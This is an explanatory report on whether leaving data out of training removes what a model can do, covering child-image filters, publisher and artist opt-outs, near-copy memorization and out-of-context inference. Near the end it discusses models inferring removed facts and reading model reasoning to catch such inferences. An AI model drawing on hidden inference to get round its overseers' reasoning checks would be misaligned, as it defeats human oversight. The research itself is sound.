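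A developer can avoid training an image model on both images of children and sexually explicit images by leaving out either one. Creţu and colleagues tested leaving out children, because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, had instead dropped images that a classifier scored as likely to be explicit. Other researchers later found that the model could still produce explicit images.

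### How many children a detector finds

To measure how well a filter works, researchers need pictures whose contents they already know. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of captioned web images. Two of the researchers labeled every picture by hand, counting anyone who looked under 18 as a child, even if the child was drawn, sculpted or had a hidden face. They found 1,675 pictures with a child and 8,262 without, and could not agree on the other 63.

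They then tested a commercial service that estimates age from faces and a language model that read only the captions. Together, the two found 75.3% of the pictures with a child. The face service found no face at all in 15.5% of the pictures with a child, for example because the child was turned away, very small or drawn. Many captions didn't indicate that a child was present either. The caption of one such picture was about athletes racing at national trials. When the researchers made the face service treat more borderline faces as children, its detection rate rose from 64.1% to 74.9%, but it raised 5.5 times as many false alarms.

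Creţu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tested more than 20 methods on these pictures and on 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with visible faces. The methods included age estimators, word lists for searching captions, and models that answer questions about a picture. The best method on the Conceptual Captions pictures combined a question-answering model with a list of 556 words for children. The word search also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". The combined method found 93.9% of the pictures with a child, but also flagged 35% of those without one.

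Caetano and colleagues reported a detection rate of 99.0%. But they tested only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and they didn't count drawings of children.

On LAION-Face, a different combination did best, finding 92.4% of the pictures with a child. Creţu and colleagues estimated that running it on the whole dataset would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days, so they reused the Conceptual Captions filter, which found only 87.3% of those pictures.

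### From detection rate to residue

The number of pictures a filter misses depends on the size of the dataset as well as the detection rate:

residue = N × p × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of images, p is the share that show a child, and d is the detection rate. In Conceptual Captions, about 41.9% of images contain people and 16.9% of those show a child, so p is about 7.1%. The table gives the calculation for both datasets.

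| | Conceptual Captions | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2,267,817 | 34,325,695 |
| Share showing a child | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Images showing a child | about 161,000 | about 4,085,000 |
| Share of those the filter misses | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Residue | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Share of all images discarded | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Children as a share of the images kept | 0.6% | 2.1% |

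By these estimates, about three quarters of the images discarded from Conceptual Captions showed no child. The number of images of children left in LAION-Face is less certain, because the detection rate comes from only 237 pictures of children. Sampling error in that rate alone means the number could be anywhere from about 350,000 to 690,000.

Commercial models train on far more data. LAION-2B-en, a dataset used to train early Stable Diffusion models, has 2.3 billion captioned images. If 7% of them showed a child and a filter found 93.9% of those, it would miss about 10 million.

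How much it matters if a filter misses some pictures depends on how many pictures a model needs to learn from. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated that number for individual faces and art styles. They counted how often hundreds of celebrities, politicians and art styles appeared in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models, then compared the models' pictures with the originals. The models began to imitate a face or style recognizably when the training data contained between 200 and 600 images of it.

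Pictures of children vary much more than pictures of one person, so this threshold may not apply to them. But if 600 pictures were enough, a filter for LAION-2B-en could miss only about one in 270,000 pictures of children. The best filter that Creţu and colleagues tested misses about one in 16.

### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each dataset, with the same starting values and data order. Testing for abuse material itself would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. This also requires a model to combine a child with something that changes how the person looks.

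More than a thousand people recruited online (1,135) rated the pictures, with at least three rating each one, on a scale from −3 (very confident that it does not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). After adjustment for the pictures' style and quality, ratings for the filtered models were lower by 2.4 points on Conceptual Captions and 2.1 points on LAION-Face, so filtering clearly made it harder to get such a picture.

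The pictures were still not rare. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues calculated that 12 attempts were enough to bring this chance to 95% for the filtered Conceptual Captions model, and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. A single attempt therefore succeeded roughly 23% of the time for the first model and 30% for the second.

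However, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked much older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. After adjustment for style and quality, the difference was at least six years for every wording of the request that the researchers tried. Given the same request and the same starting random noise, a filtered and an unfiltered model often produced nearly the same picture, with similar clothes, pose and background, but the person in the filtered model's picture was older.

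The number of attempts doesn't reflect this change, because a 17-year-old and a six-year-old both count as children. The filter probably removed more of the models' ability to depict young children than the 12 attempts suggest.

Later training on children's images largely cancels the effect of filtering. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering gives closed models limited protection and open models none, although Thorn's recommendation is meant for open models.

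They also simulated a filter that misses nothing by using a cartoon character that appeared only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, each tried five times. Exclusion worked in this case, at least until someone trained the model further. But the character was distinctive, whereas children closely resemble the adults who stay in the data, so a perfect filter for children might not work as well.

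### Playgrounds, women and mothers

A filter that removes every picture with a child also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues tested what else the models lost by having each one generate 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a woman and 50 of a mother.

Filtering made raters 2.3 points less confident, on the seven-point scale, that the LAION-Face model's pictures of playgrounds showed playgrounds. It had no significant effect on ratings of the Conceptual Captions model's playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues suggest this is because every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and faces at playgrounds are mostly children's. More than half of the pictures in Conceptual Captions contain no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

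The filtered models could draw women as easily as before, and the Conceptual Captions model became better at drawing recognizable mothers, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures of mothers also showed children. But the mothers were 12.5 years older on Conceptual Captions and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model was also more likely to show women and mothers in paintings or other artwork instead of photographs. Creţu and colleagues noticed more mothers with head coverings in the filtered models' pictures, but didn't test this formally.

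Filtering out pictures of children can raise the average age of the mothers left in a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of mothers, each showing a different woman. Seventy of the women are 30 years old, and 60 of those are with a child. The other 30 are 60 years old, and 10 of those are with a child. The average age is 39. A filter that drops every picture with a child leaves 10 younger women and 20 older ones, which raises the average age to 50. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not bring the average back down, because the filter would remove the same proportions. Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to make playgrounds easier for a model to draw again, but not to correct this kind of bias.

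False alarms explain only part of the problem. The researchers trained another pair of models with filters that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. Mothers in the LAION-Face model's images were no longer significantly older than those in the unfiltered model's images. But mothers in the Conceptual Captions model's images were still 13.6 years older, and its playgrounds were now significantly less recognizable than without filtering.

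A developer who checked only overall image quality could easily miss all this. Filtering made a significant difference in only two of eight comparisons on a standard measure that compares generated pictures with real ones.

These side effects show that a model learns part of what "mother" and "playground" mean from pictures of children. Just as OpenAI's people-free model learned from pictures of toys to associate pink with girls, a model can probably learn about children from pictures that don't show them, such as those of small chairs, school corridors and women pushing strollers. A stricter filter could remove these pictures too, but the model would then lose even more of its knowledge of mothers and playgrounds.

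### How far the results carry

The models in these experiments were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would protect even less in a larger model, because the same detection rate would leave more pictures of children in its larger training set and a more capable model would learn more from them. In line with this, filtering left about 53 times as many pictures of children in LAION-Face as in Conceptual Captions, and the model trained on LAION-Face needed fewer attempts. But LAION-Face is also larger overall, consists entirely of pictures with faces, and had a higher proportion of children left after filtering, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

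Each filtered model also came from a single training run. The drop in ratings and the change in age are large and appear in both datasets, so they are probably not due to chance. Side effects that appeared in only one dataset are less certain.

The substitute concept, people wearing glasses, is a more serious limitation, because such pictures usually show a face and ordinary clothes. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that a model's ability to produce it may differ. The experiment supports the claim that a filtered model can still combine a child with another concept, but it isn't a reliable measure of how hard it would be to produce the combination that worries Thorn.

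The count of successes may also be too high. It included every rating made with at least slight confidence, and some raters may have mistaken young adults for teenagers. Nobody can calculate the share removed without knowing how often that happens. Measuring it would require pictures from a model trained only on images of adults, or photographs of people known to be adults.

Creţu and colleagues reused a ready-made text encoder, so the filtered models could draw on what it had already learned about the word "child". The results are therefore realistic for image models built in the usual way, but they don't show what would happen if every component were trained without data about children.

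### Residue or correlated data

A filtered model may be able to draw a child because the filter missed some pictures of children, or because the model can generalize from pictures of adults and of the places and objects around children. Better detection, or paying people to check pictures by hand, would reduce only the number of missed pictures. To deal with the second cause, a developer would have to remove much more than pictures of children, perhaps all pictures of people, or rely on other safeguards.

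The results so far fit both explanations, including the finding that the children in the pictures were older. If detectors miss teenagers more often than toddlers, the residue consists mostly of teenagers, and the model learns to draw them. But a model that had seen only adults might draw young-looking adults whom raters take for 15-year-olds. Creţu and colleagues think that better detection might one day remove enough pictures to prevent direct misuse, which would work only if residue is the main cause. They suggest studying which pictures of children a model actually learns from, since a child in the far background may contribute little.

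Verma and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate the two causes, although they had individual faces and art styles in mind. A researcher starts with a dataset that contains no pictures of the subject, adds k pictures of it, and trains a model from scratch. The researcher then repeats this with other values of k. Verma and colleagues considered the experiment impractical, estimating that it would cost $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 available pictures.

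For children, the most informative model would be the one with k = 0. Let r(k) be the share of a model's pictures in which raters see a child, and let b be the share of photographs of adults in which they mistakenly see one. Then

effect of correlated data = r(0) − b

effect of residue = r(k) − r(0)

This experiment looks feasible on a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions. After automated filtering, roughly 520,000 pictures of people would remain, and checking them by hand at five seconds each would take about 700 hours. Creţu and colleagues trained each of their Conceptual Captions models in five days on four graphics processors, so training models for five values of k would take 25 days on the same equipment. The experiment would also need a text encoder trained without data about children, because otherwise r(0) would include a ready-made encoder's knowledge of them.

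Researchers should report the results separately by age. A model trained without pictures of children might still draw convincing 16-year-olds, because they look much like young adults, but it might take hundreds or thousands of pictures of children in the training data before a model could draw a toddler. In that case, better detection would protect young children but do little for teenagers.

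## Whether opted-out people, publishers and artists leave the model

A filter that excludes children has to recognize them in millions of pictures. An opt-out is easier to apply, because whoever opts out tells the developer which website or account to leave out. It is harder to exclude what other people post, such as a newspaper's articles copied to other sites, friends' pictures of someone who has objected, and an artist's paintings uploaded by fans.

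### What an opt-out covers

Publishers usually opt out through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which crawlers may copy its pages. The file applies only to that website, and a change to it applies only from the day the owner makes it. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, holds web pages going back to 2008. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, point out that the archive follows a site's rules at the time of each visit. The archive may therefore still hold pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers.

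Developers can apply a website's current opt-out to pages collected before it opted out. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team checked websites' robots.txt rules as of January 2025 and applied them to everything in its datasets, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text. If the team could not retrieve a site's robots.txt file, it assumed permission, so a newspaper that had closed and taken down its website could not opt out.

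Only the person who runs a website can edit its robots.txt, so a painter who posts work on a gallery's site or a social network depends on the gallery or network to refuse crawlers.

A contract might also weaken a publisher's opt-out. In October 2026, Meta announced terms for business accounts that would have let it use content from connected websites to train and improve its products. A newspaper that blocked crawlers might have given Meta this permission by keeping its business account. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, reports that Meta first postponed the change and dropped the word "train". A Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms, and in November Meta put them on hold.

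Account settings such as those OpenAI and Anthropic offer individuals cover what passes through one account. Meta trains on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions on Facebook and Instagram, including old ones, according to Hamburg's data protection authority (2025). Users can keep a post out by making it private. In the EU and the UK, where people have a legal right to object, they can also fill in a form, which affects future training. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found separate options in October 2026 for objecting to use by Meta's AI and by third parties. Neither appeared when her location was in the United States.

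### Posts about someone who has objected

Meta promises in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to honor every objection. But the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that an objection covers only what the person published, not what other users post about them. On its 2025 objection form, Meta warned that it might still use information about people who object, or who have never used its products, to develop its AI if someone shares a picture of them publicly or mentions them in a public post or caption. Fortune (2025) reported the same exception. In PolitiFact's example, a user posts a public photo with a caption naming a friend who has no account, and Meta could train on both the photo and the caption.

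According to Goodwin, Meta has another form for objecting to content that others share, and people without an account can also use it. To honor such a request fully, Meta would have to find every picture and mention of the person, which is much harder than skipping an account.

People who opt out can still have their private messages used for training. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one person can share another's messages even if the other has objected. In December 2025, Facebook extended its privacy policy to cover what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Meta lists conversations with its AI among its sources of training data. Norway's data protection authority thinks that people can opt out but can hardly ever be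 sure their data is left out, according to *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (Digi.no, 2026).

These exceptions determine what data Meta may use, which doesn't establish what its models learn. A model probably learns little about a private person from a few captions, because models usually memorize a detail only when it is repeated. Objecting also does little to change what a model learns about similar people, since random opt-outs leave the general patterns in the data. The exceptions matter most for people whom many others write about. Similarly, a model can learn a publisher's stories from other sites that repeat them.

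### Facts that other sites repeat

Fan and colleagues tested what a model loses when its developer respects publishers' opt-outs. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each from a collection of educational web pages. For the filtered model, they dropped the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages. For a third model, they also dropped 1,158 news outlets, which removed roughly another 4%.

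They then wrote two tests of 1,000 questions each from New York Times articles. In one, the model had to pick the passage that came next in an article. In the other, it had to answer questions about facts in the articles. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Unfiltered | Opt-outs respected | News outlets removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
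| Picking the real continuation of a Times article | 50.6 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| Facts from Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

Neither exclusion made much difference to scores on the general tests. Fan and colleagues suspect that many smaller publishers supply the knowledge lost when the major ones are excluded.

Excluding a newspaper's pages from training can remove its wording from a model but leave the facts it reported. Suppose the newspaper reveals that a mayor's brother owns the company that won a bridge contract, and 50 other sites report this in their own words. All 51 pages train the model to connect the mayor, the brother and the company, but only the newspaper's page trains it to produce the newspaper's opening sentence. Leaving out that page removes every copy of the sentence but only about 2% of the pages that state the fact.

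The general tests are consistent with this explanation, but they are a weak check on facts that one publisher reported first. Fan and colleagues also found no drop in performance on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, even when the news outlets were left out of the training data. Those questions came from a fact-checking site and from edits to Wikipedia, so they tend to cover facts that many sites repeat.

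The questions about Times articles are a better check, and the filtered model did slightly worse on them. Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting opt-outs deprives a model of some specific knowledge. But the gap is only 14 questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Another of their models, which trained on the opted-out sites only in the last tenth of its training, scored 26.9%, lower than the model that never trained on them. The unfiltered model also knew little. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%. A larger model would have more knowledge that filtering could remove, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a newspaper's exclusive reporting survives an opt-out.

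Excluding opted-out sites had its clearest effect on medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded opted-out sites, then continued training it on 100 billion more. Including the opted-out medical sites in the added data raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of claims about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news sites or math and science sites brought no consistent gain. This is probably because newspapers cover the same events as each other, while few other sites restate the details of a medical paper.

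Opting out does little to keep a fact out of a model unless the publisher is almost the only source. An exclusive story is well protected only until other sites pick it up. Likewise, a person's objection won't keep their birthday out of the training data if 30 friends mention it every year.

### Republished text

Removing a newspaper's website from the training data can leave copies of its text on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched their datasets for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive tokens with a page from the Times website. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents had such a match. Afterward, 0.267% still did, even though the filter had dropped the newspaper's own site. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many were republished Times text.

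For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. The site had republished the matching text from elsewhere, so its opt-out could hardly have removed it. These figures count documents with at least one matching passage, and a single long quotation is enough for a match, so they don't measure how much of a publisher's text survives.

The filtered model did reproduce less of the Times. Fan and colleagues gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 articles and let it continue. The longest stretch that matched the real article was, on average, 8% shorter for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one. In two families of models from other developers, larger models produced longer matches than smaller ones, so filtering might make a bigger difference in a large model.

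### Deleting text that a model can recite

A more thorough developer could search the whole dataset for a publisher's text and delete it from every site. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether this would work. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages exactly.

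They deleted those passages from the dataset and trained a model from scratch on the rest. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, it could complete about 1%. But this also removed 31% of the dataset, compared with 0.05% for exact matching.

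Most of the surviving passages had near-duplicates in the data. One, from a genealogy website, contained questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms looked like. The site has the same questions about other families, so even if the McSweeney passage is deleted, a model can learn the wording from those pages and take the name from the prompt.

Other passages survived because the dataset contained pieces of them too short for the filter to catch. Under the strictest filter, most of the surviving passages were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model produced a passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to follow.

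The 40% is a share of the passages that the first model had already memorized, not an estimate of how much of a newspaper a model would still reproduce after an opt-out. The examples are mostly stock text, such as citation formats, product descriptions and a standard definition of dyslexia. An ordinary news paragraph would seldom be among the memorized passages. An opt-out also removes different text than exact matching does. It removes a publisher's whole site, including templates that exact matching would leave in place, but it leaves copies on other sites, even exact ones.

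Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on damaged copies of short texts, using up to 2,000 copies of each. The texts, which included part of a Times article, were too new for existing models to have trained on. In one version, the researchers replaced half the tokens with random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original text word for word. The method works because the damage falls in different places in each copy, so the model can fill a gap in one copy from the others.

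In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the work while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The model recited 74.4% of the test passages, although its training data never contained them word for word. They altered 1.1 billion tokens for this experiment, which suggests that they planted damaged copies instead of deleting passages. If so, their result shouldn't be compared with the 40%. It still shows that a model can also reconstruct a text during its initial training, when most of its data is unrelated to that text.

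When people copy news articles, they quote excerpts, make typing errors and change headlines. This has effects similar to deliberately damaging the text, but milder. Nobody is likely to publish 2,000 deliberately damaged versions of one article.

### How much a near-copy counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) of Imperial College London found that a near-copy of this kind can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Ntumba (2026) writes in the university's own account, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, that copies with 10% of the text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect. Copies with half the text changed still contribute something.

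As a rough guide, one can add these contributions up:

effective copies = exact copies + w × near-copies

Here w is the weight of a near-copy, between 0 and 1. If an article appears once on a newspaper's site and ten other sites publish lightly edited versions, each with a weight of 0.7, the model trains on the equivalent of eight copies. The newspaper's opt-out removes one of them. The sum is a simplification, since nobody has shown that the effects of copies add up this way.

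Near-copies are common in real training data. Ntumba reports that passages with 1,000 exact duplicates also had more than 20,000 near-copies. An earlier version of the study, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), looked at passages with fewer duplicates in The Pile, a large open dataset for training language models. One in ten passages that occurred 32 times had more than 32 additional near-copies. This is an undercount, because the researchers searched only among passages that had exact duplicates. Developers routinely remove repeated text from their datasets, but standard methods leave these near-copies in place.

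Shilov and colleagues also found that memorization depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. This supports the explanation for why excluding an article removes its wording from a model more readily than its facts. Retelling the bridge story in new words helps a model learn who owns the company, but does little to help it recite the original article.

Developers can also make recitation harder during training. The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish, which skips a small share of the tokens when it adjusts the parameters, so that the model doesn't learn a passage in full. The team tested it by planting passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and the method largely prevented the models from reciting them. Liu and colleagues' experiment with damaged copies suggests that a model may still learn a whole passage if training skips different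 tokens in near-copies of it.

How well an opt-out protects wording therefore depends on how widely the text has spread. If a local paper's articles appear only on its own website, a model from a developer who honors the paper's opt-out should be unable to recite them. A news agency can't expect the same, because hundreds of newspapers print its stories with small changes. The developer would also have to find and remove near-copies on other sites, which risks removing much unrelated text.

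### Learning a style from a few paintings

Artists often worry more about imitations of their style than about copies of a particular picture. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image model needs to train on art at all before it can imitate a painter. They removed photographs that contained artwork from a large collection, leaving 9.11 million. One filter searched the captions for art-related words, and another compared each picture with such words.

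The exclusion was unusually thorough. The researchers trained both the autoencoder and the image-generating network from scratch on these photographs, and they reused a text encoder that had been trained only on text. That text may have mentioned Picasso, but the encoder had no pictures to connect with his name.

Some artwork remained. The researchers checked 10,000 pictures by hand before filtering and 10,000 afterward. The number containing artwork fell from 315 to about 70, or 0.7%, which suggests about 65,000 such pictures in the whole filtered dataset. Most of the 70 were photographs of sculptures, logos or installations. None were paintings, though a sample of that size can't rule out about 2,700 paintings among the dataset's 9.11 million pictures. Verma and colleagues found that models need at least 200 pictures to imitate a single style, so a few thousand paintings by many different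 artists would probably not explain the model's later behavior.

The researchers chose 17 painters with distinctive styles and collected between 9 and 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. For each painter they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the finished model behaves. An image model learns by predicting the random noise that a program has added to a picture. The adapter's training minimized

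‖adapted prediction − actual noise‖² + 50 × ‖adapted prediction − original prediction‖²

For the first term, the caption of the painting ends with a new phrase that stands for the painter's style, so the model learns to connect the two. For the second, the caption omits the phrase, and the adapted model has to match the original model's prediction. The adapter therefore changes pictures mainly when a user asks for the style.

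To judge the results, 42 people gave 2,242 usable answers. They saw three real paintings by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. When one picture came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on 600 million images, 76.2% preferred the adapted model. Part of that advantage comes from the example paintings, since Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. When the researchers combined Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, which transfers the style of a reference picture, raters chose the adapted model only 31.5% of the time.

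Training on art still helps. On an automatic measure of style, StyleAligned scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. The comparison can't show whose art made the difference, because Stable Diffusion's training data probably included works by the same 17 painters along with many millions of pictures by other people.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues also estimated which training pictures most influenced a generated picture. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all his paintings, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, photographs ranked first. Such estimates are approximate, but they suggest that much of what a model needs to imitate a painter, such as how to draw people, streets and light, comes from pictures unrelated to the painter.

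The experiment left out nearly all art, far more than one artist's opt-out would remove. If a single painter opts out, the model still trains on everyone else's paintings, including those by followers with a similar style. Given a few examples of the painter's work, this model would probably learn the style at least as easily as the experiment's model, which started with photographs.

Opting out can still make it harder to imitate an artist by name. A model trained on fewer than a few hundred of an artist's pictures probably won't reproduce the style when a user types the artist's name, provided that fans haven't posted more copies elsewhere. That protects the artist from casual users of a hosted service that accepts only text, but not from someone who downloads a model and trains an adapter on 20 of the artist's paintings. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues present their method as a way to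 build image models with artists' consent, but concede that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style.

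## Whether a model can rebuild missing facts from what remains

A newspaper's story can remain in the training data after the newspaper opts out, because other sites repeat it. Other facts are not stated in any remaining document but can be inferred by combining several. For example, if one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's home and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model capable of out-of-context reasoning could work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia. If models did this well, a developer could remove every statement of a fact and still end up with a model that knew it.

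### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, were the first to show that a language model can infer a fact from hints scattered over thousands of training documents. They were concerned that a developer might remove a dangerous fact from the training data but leave indirect evidence of it. To test this with harmless facts, they gave five well-known cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or compass direction between the labeled city and another city identified by name.

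The distance from Sydney to City 50337 places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually shows which one is right. A few distances together nearly identify the city as Paris, though no single one does. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from City 50337, so the model couldn't simply learn the names of its neighbors. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

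The researchers then asked the model which city the label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. A model might say "Paris" often without knowing which label stood for Paris, so the researchers also measured how often it gave the same answer when asked about a randomly chosen label. For a model that always names one of the five cities, that baseline averages 20%.

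When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model essentially failed to identify the city. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the city during training rather than by recalling distances when asked.

Another task shows that models can accumulate weak statistical evidence. The researchers trained models on single flips of a biased coin, which came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave in its answers.

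GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but Treutlein and colleagues warn that the two may differ in design and fine-tuning as well as size. They also found the ability unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, and were poor on the more complex tasks. They thought it unlikely that the models of the time, which are now several generations old, would do anything similar where safety was at stake, because that would take much more complex reasoning of this kind. Ordinary training data is more varied than a dataset built for the purpose, which they thought could make such inferences harder or easier.

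In the experiment, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the label to it. This is closer to identifying a person behind a pseudonym, such as a patient in a case report whom the local paper also describes, than to rebuilding facts about someone excluded from training. If a developer removes every document about a person, the model has no knowledge of that person to connect the hints to.

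### The same test on facts about people

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether language models could infer unstated facts about invented people. They fine-tuned five open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on statements about where each person lived. For a fifth of the people, the training data also gave the language they spoke, and the models had to infer it for the rest.

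All five models ranked the right language first, or very nearly first, among ten possible answers. They had probably learned from their earlier training that people in Paris speak French. But the researchers also made up links, for example between a person's country and the programming language they use. In 17 of the 20 combinations of a model and a made-up link, the answer that fit the link ranked better than third out of ten on average. Four examples per link could be enough for a model to learn it.

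Huang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of a very small model. Training tends to settle on solutions with few independent patterns, and storing "Paris goes with French" once is simpler than storing each Parisian's language separately. The model then applies the pattern to anyone it associates with Paris, whether or not it is true of them. The proof doesn't cover full-sized models, but they behaved as it would predict.

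This is an example in a language model of what Barocas and Nissenbaum call the "tyranny of the minority", with a minority as small as four people. The model did need to know where each person lived. Leaving every mention of someone out of the training data removes that fact, but a user can supply it in the prompt.

Models do much worse when they have to combine two new facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all of these facts in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, and its answer. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

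The models could recall the individual facts. They could also usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote down whom Russ had married. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. A language model processes a prompt in a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Training the earlier layers on marriages and the later ones on birthplaces didn't help.

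The models could combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document, or when they had learned one of them in their original training. After learning only that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the person who created Kevin's favorite language. A model can therefore often combine a new fact about an obscure person with common knowledge, but it can't combine two obscure facts from separate documents unless it writes out the steps.

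That limitation gives Carlos little protection, because a chatbot that writes out its reasoning can recall both facts and combine them. It matters more for a developer who hopes to spot such inferences by reading the model's reasoning, because they will appear in the text if the model can't make them silently.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained from scratch on a large public text collection. The models had to give a birth year that they could find only by first identifying another person, without writing that step down. Only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, got about half the answers right. With 500 tokens of background text, they lost most of their advantage over guessing.

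Models can also infer identity from behavior. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots and then on examples of their replies. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. A model might similarly connect an anonymous post to a description of its writer, but real people are far less distinctive than chatbots invented for a test.

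### Leaving out a whole category

In these experiments, the researchers left out particular facts about people or places but kept other mentions of them in the data. Leaving out a whole category is a harder test because the model has no members of it to learn from.

Some missing facts leave no trace in earlier text. If nobody foresaw a war, for example, text written before it contains almost nothing from which a model could rebuild it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained only on text from before a cutoff date and reports how well they predicted short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The models' errors began to rise shortly before the cutoff and were higher for events after it.

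A model may not learn a missing concept even when the remaining data is closely related to it. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models the size of GPT-2 could discover the number zero from arithmetic that never used it. They could not, but they improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples of zero. Models that had first learned ordinary language needed about half as many. Leaving a small number of such examples in the training data would therefore have been enough for the models to learn the concept.

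The cleanest test of excluding a category comes from biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, studies models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Category membership is easier to establish for proteins than for people because a public database records the organism each sequence comes from. The researchers left out four groups of proteins, each containing the one before it.

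| Proteins left out | Share of the training sequences |
|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect any animal, plant or other complex organism | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus close relatives from other organisms | 4.77% |

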